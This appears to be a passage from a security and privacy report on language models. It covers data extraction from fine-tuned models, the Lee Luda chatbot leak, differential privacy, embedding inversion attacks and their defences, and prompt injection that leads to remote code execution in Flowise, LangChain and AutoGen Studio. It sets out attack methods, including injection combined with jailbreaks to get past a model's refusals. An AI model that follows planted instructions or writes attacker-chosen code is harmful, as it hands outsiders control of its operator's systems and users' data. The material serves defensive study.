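The untouched model was not trained on data about these people, so its column shows how often guessing works. An attacker who knew only the usual format of the conversations did about as well as one who had the target's own record. This supports the suspicion that format also mattered in the medical-notes experiment.

An attacker left with 50 possible cities has not learned much. Success within five guesses is closer to a real disclosure, and by that measure the leak was small. For an attacker who knew only the person's name, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 0.4% to 2.5% for cities and from 2.5% to 4.6% for email addresses. Even an attacker with the rest of the record and 50 guesses found only 2.6% of dates of birth.

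Fine-tuning may expose more private data in larger models. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning did not increase email recovery for a model with 3 billion weights, but increased it by 4.8 percentage points for one with 7 billion and by 13.8 points for one with 14 billion.

All these attacks assume that the attacker can see the probabilities of possible next tokens as well as the model's text. Some commercial interfaces supply these probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists Gemini as returning the top 20 and GPT-5 and Claude as returning none. Furukawa and Oprea adapted their own method to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Knowing only names, they found 13.2% of email addresses within 50 guesses, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. Withholding the probabilities would make the attack harder, but an attacker could still estimate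 the larger ones by asking the same question many times.

### The Lee Luda chatbot

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also written Iruda, exposed private messages by a much simpler route. It played a 20-year-old student on Facebook Messenger and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In January 2021, after complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission began to investigate its developer, ScatterLab.

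According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the commission found that ScatterLab had used two of its other apps to take messages from KakaoTalk, a messaging service. It trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, and each of the chatbot's replies was a message from that database.

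The chatbot repeated real people's sentences by design, so no attacker had to extract anything from the model's weights. A stranger who received one of these sentences would usually not have known who wrote it, but a friend or former partner might have recognised it, particularly if it mentioned a name or a shared event.

ScatterLab had also shared its models and 1,431 of the messages on the code-sharing site GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's genders and relationships. The commission treated them as information that could identify particular people.

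Much of the case concerned consent. The two apps' terms mentioned "new service development", but the commission held that nobody could have understood from this that their private messages would go into a chatbot. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports two further violations: ScatterLab processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent and kept the data of users who had left.

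In April 2021 the commission fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 170 won for each of the 600,000 users. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the users who sued up to 400,000 won each. It rejected ScatterLab's defences that it had disguised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

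The commission found that ScatterLab misused and published private messages, but it did not establish how many people suffered further consequences, such as a damaged relationship.

### Removing duplicates and redacting text

Removing duplicate text is an easy defence, but it may do little to protect personal details in small datasets. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link between how often a detail appeared in the data and whether it could be recovered from the model, though no detail appeared ten times or more. Earlier studies that found a strong link examined up to 100 repetitions.

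In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on German hospital discharge summaries. A name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more.

Medical notes may be an exception, because doctors copy text from old notes into new ones. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Removing these repeats would probably help, but it would also remove some of the evidence that a condition is long-lasting.

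Redaction removes personal details from the data before training. Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio, a widely used redaction tool from Microsoft. It masked every email address and date in the test, but only 62% of locations. But just 13% of what it masked as a date or time was one, and the rest included medication quantities and postcodes.

Training on redacted data made the models worse at legitimate tasks because they learned to write placeholders. A user who asked for an email to a doctor might get one addressed to "PERSON". On tasks that needed personal details, models trained on redacted data gave answers without placeholders in 64.3% of medical cases and 84.8% of legal ones, compared with 100% of both for models trained on unredacted data.

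Even after every name is removed, a rare job, a small town and a date of surgery may together identify one person. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied supposedly private summaries of chatbot use. Knowing only the user's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the disease from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. During training, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

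P(T(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(T(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. If both are tiny, training produces almost the same range of models whether or not your record is included.

This also limits what an attacker can reconstruct. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that the attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times the chance without the model, plus δ. Suppose someone has a 0.1% chance of guessing a secret without the model. With ε = 2, the model can raise that to about 0.74% at most. With ε = 8, the formula gives almost 300%, so it sets no limit. Szep and colleagues used values of ε from 2 to 8.

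The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record as well as on ε. Patients in the medical-notes study had 14 notes each on average. If the software treats each note as a separate record, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes weakens from ε to 14ε. A respectable ε of 2 then becomes 28, which is too weak to be useful.

Liu and colleagues object that differential privacy does not limit extraction, because it limits only how much the training data raises the probability of a text. A model can still output a text that was already probable. They propose a standard based on the number of queries an attacker needs. A system meets it at level b if getting any protected passage takes at least 2^b queries on average, or about a million at b = 20.

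Their objection is strongest for copyright, because a publisher cares whether a model outputs a famous novel at all. It is weaker for private facts, because a diagnosis that anyone could have guessed without the patient's record has not leaked from that record. But it is not obvious how to calculate the chance of guessing a piece of text without the model, so a company may not know what its ε means for a particular secret.

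On the discharge summaries, differential privacy cut the number of outputs that matched any name in the dataset by more than 60%, the largest reduction Szep and colleagues found. But training was unstable and results varied a lot between runs, which can make the method hard to use in practice.

Two methods applied after training gave steadier results. One trained the model to forget selected names, and the other trained it to prefer masked text. Both need a list of personal details. ChatGPT's post-training hid memorised text without removing it, so a low leakage rate after this kind of training is weaker evidence of safety than a mathematical guarantee.

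### Can a model count as anonymous?

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a developer's duties depend partly on whether a model's weights count as personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024 that December.

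Under the opinion, authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

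The model trained on family doctors' notes would almost certainly fail this test, since an appointment reminder is easy to get. The models fine-tuned on Reddit questions would be harder to judge if the users in their training data were real. An attacker with a name and five guesses found the person's email address about two percentage points more often than before fine-tuning, and the opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

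Whether a model is anonymous can also affect whether it can lawfully be used after unlawful training. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the later operation of an anonymous model, but if the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may make later use unlawful too.

European law has since moved towards defining personal data by who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people concerned. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the General Data Protection Regulation. The court's case concerned written comments passed to a consultancy, but the same reasoning could make a model's weights personal data for a clinic that can identify patients from its appointment book, and anonymous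 for a company without such records.

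## Can private text be rebuilt from embeddings?

Attackers can often rebuild a short text from its embedding, sometimes word for word. They usually recover only part of a longer text, and they recover less when they know little about the system.

### Why organisations store embeddings

A search tool that compares embeddings computes them for every document in advance and keeps them in a vector database. It usually measures how close a question's embedding is to a stored one by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

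cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, point in the same direction, and is near 0 when they have little in common. Search software uses this score to return matching documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software adds those documents to a language model's prompt so that a chatbot can answer from a company's own files.

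Many engineers treated stored embeddings as harmless. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, say this was because a person learns nothing from looking at the numbers. A better reason was that an embedding represents a text's meaning, so it seemed that the exact wording must be lost. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, point out that an organisation might keep only the embeddings to hold less personal data.

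Embedding inversion means rebuilding a text from its embedding. It poses the greatest risk to organisations that store the original text somewhere safer than the embeddings, have deleted it, or send only the embeddings to an outside supplier. If a database holds the original text beside each embedding, a thief can read the text without inversion.

### How vec2text works

The first attacks recovered words but not their order. According to *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025), Song and Raghunathan showed in 2020 that an attacker could recover more than half the words in a text. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a language model to write a whole sentence from an embedding. Its sentences were fluent and similar in meaning to the originals. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) replicated this work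 and came within about 1–2% of the published results.

Vec2text, which John Morris and three colleagues published later in 2023, added repeated correction of the rebuilt text. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can run new text through the embedding model that produced it. One trained model writes a first guess from the stolen embedding, and the attacker embeds that guess. A second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better guess. The attacker then embeds the new guess and repeats the correction.

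Suppose the original text is "Anna Berg starts chemotherapy on 3 May" and the first guess is "Anna Burke began cancer treatment in May". The two embeddings will be close but not equal. From millions of similar wrong guesses in training, the corrector has learned which changes of wording tend to remove a given difference between embeddings.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the attack with the original trained models. For 32-token passages (about 24 words) and an open embedding model called GTR-base, the share of exact recoveries was:

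| Stage of the attack | Morris and colleagues | Repeat study |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0% | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50 corrections, with several candidate texts kept at each round | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The 92% exact-recovery rate holds up only for short passages. With OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002 and passages of about 81 tokens, both teams recovered about 8% exactly. The rebuilt passages still scored 84 out of 100 for tokens shared with the original, so an attacker looking for a name or a diagnosis may well find it in an imperfect copy.

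The attack also works badly when the passage is much shorter than those in its training data. Seputis and Langerak tested a vec2text model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly. Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% with a model trained for 32 tokens, but they did not release that model. An embedding's size doesn't reveal how long the text was, so an attacker may have to try several models.

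Seputis and Langerak also embedded passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three levels of strength: easy (such as "sandy13"), medium and hard. The 128-token model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard. The GTR-base model recovered none. Each password was embedded on its own, whereas a password in a company's files would more likely be in the middle of a message.

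### What the attacker needs

Training Vec2text took millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and an attacker must train it again for each embedding model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, call this a prohibitive assumption. It is less of an obstacle when the embedding model is a public service, because anyone can pay to embed as much public text as they like. But it would probably stop an attacker who faced a private model and had only a few leaked examples.

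Later methods needed fewer pairs of texts and their embeddings. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes how to build an imitation of the victim's embedding model from about 8,000 leaked pairs, without querying the real model.

ALGEN works with 1,000 pairs or fewer. The attacker first trains a generator to turn embeddings from the attacker's own model back into text, which takes only public data. The remaining problem is that the victim's model uses different numbers for the same meaning. To translate between them, the attacker embeds the few leaked texts with their own model and looks for the matrix W that minimises

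Σ ‖e_A − e_V W‖²

where e_V is the victim's embedding of a leaked text and e_A is the attacker's embedding of the same text. This is ordinary least-squares regression and takes a single step. The attacker then multiplies any stolen embedding by W and gives the result to the generator.

Chen and colleagues score the output with Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 41 on embeddings from two OpenAI models. With a single pair, it scored about 10. Chen and colleagues call this a partial success, but random embeddings scored 7. ALGEN recovered names, dates and numbers much less well than the text's general meaning. On OpenAI embeddings, it scored 22 out of 100 for such details overall and 14 for dates.

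Two other methods need neither leaked pairs nor a specially trained model. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, ZSinvert has a language model write a rough candidate and then paraphrase it repeatedly, keeping the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. Zero2Text builds the text one token at a time. A language model proposes continuations, and the attacker sends some of them to the victim's embedding model. A regression like ALGEN's, updated at every step, estimates how the rest would score.

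| Attack | Pairs of text and embedding | Queries to the victim's embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text (2023) | 1–5 million | At every correction |
| Transferable attack (2024) | About 8,000 | None |
| ALGEN (2025) | 1–1,000 | Only to make pairs, if none have leaked |
| ZSinvert (2025) | None | Throughout |
| Zero2Text (2026) | None | Throughout |

Attacks that need fewer resources also recover less text. On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text scored 26 on web passages and 25 on biomedical texts, which is far from word-for-word recovery. ALGEN scored 15 and 14 when its 1,000 pairs came from a different kind of text. Kim and colleagues also limited vec2text to 1,000 pairs, and it scored about 9. Their comparison shows which attack is best for someone with few resources, but it gives little evidence of how well vec2text works with the millions of pairs its makers used.

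Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows which embedding model the victim uses. Raelijohn and colleagues found a way to identify the model from a search system's results. The attacker sends the system a question, notes which documents come back, and runs the same question through each candidate model on a copy of the documents. The attacker then rules out any candidate that returns a different set. With 13 candidate models, a few questions were usually enough. The method works only if the documents are public and the right model is among the candidates.

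### How exposed are current commercial embeddings?

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text against two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained the attack on about 8.8 million web passages, which for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They then tried to rebuild 800 texts of each of five kinds, all between 60 and 80 characters long. These are the shares that matched the original exactly, apart from capital letters and stray spaces:

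| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts were requests that people might type into a chatbot. Many probably began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to rebuild, so the 47.4% figure cannot be applied to clinical notes. The figure is still worrying for a company that stores embeddings of its users' questions, particularly if each has an account number attached, because a question about symptoms can be sensitive by itself.

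Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They also did not run the attack without the real embedding as a control. This matters little for exact matches, because the attack is very unlikely to guess a whole 60-character sentence by luck, but it makes partial matches harder to interpret.

Other choices may have made the attack look weaker than it is. It ran at most five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, whereas the 92% result used 50 corrections and several candidates. It was also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens but tested on texts of perhaps 20, the kind of mismatch that hurt vec2text's performance in the repeat study.

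### Languages other than English

Yiyi Chen, Heather Lent and Johannes Bjerva extended vec2text to other languages in 2024. They found that the attack often returns text in the wrong language, and that adding noise protects embeddings from multilingual models less well than those from English-only models. Their group's follow-up work covered 20 languages. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) reports that languages with less training data were more exposed, especially those in non-Latin scripts, such as Gujarati, Punjabi and Urdu. The attack was less likely to confuse these with other languages.

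Some of this difference may come from the scoring. The usual scores count matching words, so an attack that rebuilds a French sentence in English gets almost no credit, even if it keeps all the meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a French description of an organic compound containing only carbon came back as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". So a language the attack rarely confuses with others will score higher even if no more of the meaning leaks.

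ALGEN's scores for ada-002 embeddings were similar for English (24), French (23) and Spanish (21) when the generator had been trained in the same language as the text. German scored only 10, but the German generator was much worse even at rebuilding text from the attacker's own embeddings, so the low score is weak evidence that German text is safer. *LAGO* (2025) improves on ALGEN by accounting for how closely languages are related, which helps an attacker who has only a handful of examples in the victim's language.

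### Prompts and gradients

An attacker without an embedding can sometimes recover text from other numbers that a model produces. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, tried to recover prompts from a language model's output. Their program, which needs the model's weights, searches for an input that would make the model produce the same output. For random prompts of up to three tokens on a very small model, it recovered 94% when given the full probabilities for 100 output tokens, but only 17% when given just the text. Longer prompts are harder to recover, and on a model with 3 billion weights the program recovered no ten-token prompts. An embedding is a much better source for an attacker because it contains hundreds of exact numbers about the whole text.

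Gradients can leak even more than embeddings. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each uses its own text to calculate a gradient, which describes how to change the model's weights, and shares the gradient instead of the text. An attacker who sees the gradient can try to rebuild the text by making up a text, calculating its gradient, and adjusting the made-up text until its gradient matches the shared one.

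In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) rebuilt training text from gradients by alternating between finding the right tokens and putting them in order. Their best recovery rate was 92.9%, for BERT-type models that classify text. Hospitals that train a shared classifier by exchanging gradients could therefore expose the notes they meant to keep on site, but only to someone who can see each hospital's individual updates.

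### Defences and their effect on search

The simplest technical defence is to add random noise to each stored embedding:

protected embedding = e + λε

Here ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. For an embedding with d entries, the noise has a length of about λ√d. GTR-base embeddings have 768 entries, so if an embedding has length 1, λ = 0.01 adds noise of length about 0.28, which changes the embedding's direction only slightly. At λ = 0.05, the noise has a length of about 1.4, which is longer than the embedding.

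Seputis and Langerak found that a noise level of λ = 0.01 gave the best balance, severely weakening vec2text while search still worked well. But the same noise hardly affected ALGEN, whose score on GTR-base embeddings fell from 37 to 34. The noise probably affects vec2text more because vec2text depends on small differences between embeddings, whereas ALGEN mostly recovers the gist. Raising λ to 0.05 cut ALGEN's score to 22, but also cut the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings from 60.5% to 46.5%, not far above the 40.5% it reached with random numbers.

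Rounding each entry to one of 256 values, known as 8-bit quantisation, did better in the repeat study. On one collection of arguments, it cut the overlap between rebuilt and original text (measured by BLEU, another score out of 100) from 59 to 19 without changing search quality. On a collection of short questions from the website Quora, it cut the overlap only from 36 to 27.

These tests used attack models trained on clean embeddings, but a competent attacker would adapt. Seputis and Langerak warn that someone who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that trains a network to remove the noise, then trains the inverter and corrector on the denoised embeddings. A defence that stops only the original vec2text therefore gives little protection.

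A form of differential privacy that adds calibrated noise to each embedding may be stronger than Chen and colleagues suggest. On the OpenAI embeddings, the ALGEN attack scored 38 without this protection and between 11 and 13 with it, about the same as the score of 12 for random embeddings. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested was effective, and say that ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its original score under this one. At the weakest privacy setting, the protected embeddings were still almost as useful for classification as the originals, but Chen and colleagues did not test search. Kim and colleagues report that differential privacy fails to stop another attack, Zero2Text.

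Secret transformations of embeddings need not harm search, but two simple ones give little protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes multiplying every embedding by a secret number. An attacker could undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1, since multiplying an embedding by a positive number doesn't change its direction. Shuffling the order of the entries lowered ALGEN's score on OpenAI embeddings only from 38 to 34, because an attacker with a few shuffled examples can learn a matrix that reverses the shuffle.

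Access control protects embeddings without reducing search quality because it leaves them unchanged. Elaasar and Lopes recommend that organisations decide how to protect stored embeddings, and how long to keep them, based on how sensitive the original text is. For example, if a patient asks a clinic to delete a message, the clinic should also delete the message's embedding.

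## How does prompt injection lead to remote code execution?

Prompt injection leads to remote code execution when software runs code or commands that a model wrote under an attacker's influence. The injected text only changes what the model writes, so the attacker's code can run only if a developer has connected the model's output to something that can execute it, such as a Python interpreter.

### Why models can't reliably separate instructions from data

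Prompt injection resembles an older database attack called SQL injection, which was possible because many websites pasted a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the standard database language. When a site asked for a surname to search for, a visitor could type a fragment of SQL instead and make the database run it, and might then read or delete other people's records.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. The database treats that text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

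Language models receive everything as one sequence of tokens, so they have no built-in way to separate instructions from data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Developers can put markers around a web page to label it as data, or train the model to disregard instructions inside it. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow the page's instructions.

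Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection helps explain how the flaw arises but is misleading about how to fix it. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks a privilege tricks a program that has it into acting for them. On this view, developers should assume that anyone who can get text into the prompt may be able to use every tool the model can use.

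### The discovery of prompt injection

More than one group found prompt injection in 2022. The AI safety company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, and later described the report in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 11 September, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 followed an instruction in text it was supposed to translate. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Academic papers often credit Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, who published a study of it that year.

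Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat the new attack.

An early incident caused mostly embarrassment. That September, Twitter users hijacked a GPT-3 bot that the job site Remoteli.io used to promote remote work. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they made it post ridiculous phrases, hundreds of people joined in, and the bot soon went offline. The injection worked, but it could not lead to code execution because the bot only posted its output as tweets.

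### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The people who hijacked the Remoteli.io bot sent it messages themselves, which is direct injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they built. When Bing Chat read a web page for a user, it could follow instructions on the page that the user couldn't see.

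Planted text can also arrive in a shared code library, or an attacker can trick users into pasting it into a chatbot. David C gives the example of a job applicant who knows that the recruiter will have a model score the CV and hides an instruction in it, which requires no access to the recruiter's system.

Greshake and colleagues write that retrieved text can act as "arbitrary code". This is an analogy: a model can follow planted text much as a computer follows a program. It does not mean that the victim's computer runs a program the attacker chose.

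Jailbreaking also uses carefully written text, but it usually has a different target:

| Attack | Who writes the text | What the attacker tries to override | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The user | The developer's limits on what the model may produce | People harmed by the content |
| Direct injection | The user | The application's instructions | The application's operator and other users |
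| Indirect injection | An outsider | The instructions of the application and its user | The user, or the user's employer |

In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison said people often confuse moderation, which is meant to stop a model from saying bad things, with security, which is meant to stop an attacker from using the model to leak private data or trigger tools.

Some researchers treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, and an attacker may need both. If an application's model writes Python but refuses to write obviously malicious code, the attacker has to change the model's task through prompt injection and overcome the refusal with a jailbreak.

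### From text to running code

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, describes a website that solves maths problems. A visitor types a problem in ordinary language, and the website adds it to a prompt. The model replies with a short program that should calculate the answer, and the website runs the program in an interpreter.

An attacker types something other than a maths problem to try to make the model write a different program. If the website runs that program, it might encrypt the connected database or send the database's contents to the attacker.

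The program runs with the website's permissions because the operating system sets permissions by the account a program runs under, regardless of who influenced its code. If the website's account can read every customer's record, so can the attacker's program.

An agent's model may output a request to use a tool, for example to convert a file with a given name. A badly written tool might paste that name into a system command without checking it. If the name contains a second command, the computer runs both. Security specialists knew this flaw as command injection long before language models existed.

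Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examine eight classic web flaws that attackers might reach through a model. They conclude that the model usually gives attackers a way to influence a part of the application that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself.

Some of these routes lead to code execution even though the developer never meant to run the model's output. Many websites build their pages with a template engine, a program that fills in gaps in a standard page and can evaluate small expressions. If a developer passes the model's reply to the engine as part of the template, the engine may execute what looks like ordinary text. In another documented case, DeepSeek's chat page displayed a model's reply as active web content, so a script in the reply could run in the user's browser and read the token that kept the user logged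 in. The script would not by itself give an attacker control of DeepSeek's servers.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built a test application and tried five attacks on it with each of seven models. The attacks aimed to make the server send web requests it should not, which is less serious than running code. The application's design made the attacks possible, but their success varied substantially depending on the model.

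### The first systematic search for these flaws

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched for places where software runs model-written code without proper protection. They began with 11 frameworks. Frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex are ready-made code that developers use to connect models to other software.

Their program, LLMSmith, looked for chains of calls from the functions app developers use to functions that execute text as code. About one chain in seven was a false alarm, for instance because an attacker could not control what reached the dangerous function. The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

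Liu and colleagues then attacked 51 public applications that might contain such flaws. They ran their own code on 16 and injected database commands into another. They could take lasting control of the server on 14 of the 16 and gain full administrator rights on four.

The 34 failures are just as informative:

| Reason for failure | Applications |
|---|---|
| The application crashed or malfunctioned | 13 |
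| It could not run code | 10 |
| It restricted what users could type | 3 |
| It protected the server from the code | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 6 |

Ten applications were safe from this attack simply because nothing executed the model's output. They weren't always easy to identify. One seemed to be running the researchers' commands, but the model was making up plausible results.

The 16 successes out of 51 can't be used to estimate how many applications are vulnerable. The researchers found 24 of the applications by searching public code for functions they already knew to be dangerous, and 13 of the 16 successes came from this group. Only three of the 27 applications they found through app markets ran the researchers' code. However, another 13 applications malfunctioned and couldn't be properly tested. Excluding them raises the success rate from 31% to 42%.

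Seven of the 16 successful attacks needed extra techniques to get past the model's refusals or the application's long instructions. Two more had to escape restrictions on the code. The frameworks' built-in instructions often diluted a short malicious request, which provided protection their developers hadn't intended.

Several frameworks and hosting services added warnings after the researchers reported the flaws. The teams behind eight of the 11 frameworks replied within a day or two, though fixes often took much longer. App developers did not answer seven of the reports sent to them.

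In a more recent study, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models. Five researchers read through them and found 41 (1.4%) that an attacker could exploit only through a model's behaviour. Many of the rest were ordinary flaws in AI software. In one, a malicious model file can run code as soon as a program loads it, before the model has produced any tokens.

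Of the 41 flaws, 20 involved running code or expressions that the model had generated, another seven involved database queries it had written, and seven involved its choice or use of tools. Just over half were rated "critical" in severity, a larger share than among ordinary flaws. This is unsurprising, since most of them let a model's output directly control something powerful. Ma and colleagues left out doubtful cases, so 41 may be slightly too low.

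### A worked example: Flowise

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported several flaws, including one in a LangChain function for asking questions about tables stored as CSV, a simple text format. LangChain did not check the code that the model wrote before running it. In 2026, researchers found serious flaws in a similar feature of Flowise, an open-source tool for building chatbots and agents by dragging boxes.

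Suppose a shop uses Flowise's CSV Agent to let staff ask about its orders, and someone asks for the average order in May. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), an advisory about the first of the flaws, describes what happens next:

1. Flowise reads the table and extracts the name and type of each column.
2. It writes a prompt that contains these names, the question, and an instruction to reply only with Python code that analyses the table.
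3. The model replies with code.
4. Flowise compares the code with a list of forbidden patterns and rejects it if any of them match.
5. If none match, Flowise runs the code on its server and returns the answer.

At step 2, the attacker submits their own text in place of the question. The attack succeeds if the model writes harmful code and the list doesn't block it. The code then runs under the same account as Flowise. The attacker doesn't need to log in, but must be able to message a chatbot that uses the CSV Agent.

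The prompt included an instruction to avoid file and system operations. But the model could follow the attacker's instructions instead, and the server would run whatever code the model returned.

GitLab adds that an attacker with a Flowise account could replace the model with their own server, which would return harmful code. This attack doesn't involve prompt injection. The underlying mistake was running code from an untrusted source, and prompt injection let people without an account supply that code.

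Flowise fixed the first flaw in version 3.1.0, and the advisory appeared on 21 April 2026. Two days later, the company received a report of another flaw in the same feature, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The official record of this second flaw, CVE-2026-70477, is MITRE's *Flowise* (2026), which confirms that the model's code could again get past the list of forbidden patterns and run on an unprotected interpreter. Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.3.

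The list failed twice in a row, which suggests it was the wrong kind of defence. Python has many ways to write the same operation, and a list of forbidden patterns has to cover every dangerous one.

Flowise ran the code in Pyodide, the same tool that had protected two of the applications in the 2023 study. Those applications ran Pyodide in each visitor's browser, so an attacker could harm only their own computer. Flowise ran it on the server without isolation, which removed that protection.

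Some coverage gives CVE-2026-70477 a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE* (2026) attributes to the Zero Day Initiative. The official record gives 9.5, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) gives 9.0 on an older version of the scale. GitLab gives 9.8 to the earlier flaw, which it rates as easier to exploit. All these scores count as critical.

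In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the official record that a proof of concept existed and that a successful attack would have "total" technical impact. It did not list any attacks on real victims.

### A chain of weaknesses: AutoJack

In Flowise, one faulty check was the only barrier between the model's code and the server. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a less direct route, which it called AutoJack. It affected a development version of AutoGen Studio, a program for building and testing agents. Developers typically run AutoGen Studio on their own computers, sometimes alongside an agent that can browse the web.

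AutoGen Studio had an internal service that started helper programs for agents. The service had three weaknesses:

- It trusted connections that appeared to come from the same computer.
- The login check skipped it, even if the developer had turned logins on.
- It started whatever program the connection named, without checking that this was a genuine helper.

AutoGen Studio would reject a connection from a malicious page open in the developer's ordinary browser, but it accepted the connection as local if a browsing agent on the same computer opened the page. The page could then name a program, and AutoGen Studio would start it under the developer's account. In Microsoft's demonstration, the program was a calculator.

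None of the weaknesses was enough by itself. The maintainers changed the login check and stopped connections from specifying the program directly, so attackers could no longer combine the weaknesses.

The model's role was much smaller here than in Flowise. It didn't have to write any harmful code, because the command came from the web page's own script. The agent only had to open the page, which could happen through prompt injection or because a user innocently asked for a summary of it. A model that refused every request for malicious code would therefore have given no protection.

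The flaw put few people at risk because the vulnerable service never appeared in AutoGen Studio's published package. It affected only developers who had built the program from its GitHub code during a limited period. But many developer tools trust connections from the same computer, which is dangerous when an agent on that computer can open any web page.

### What the attacker gains and who pays

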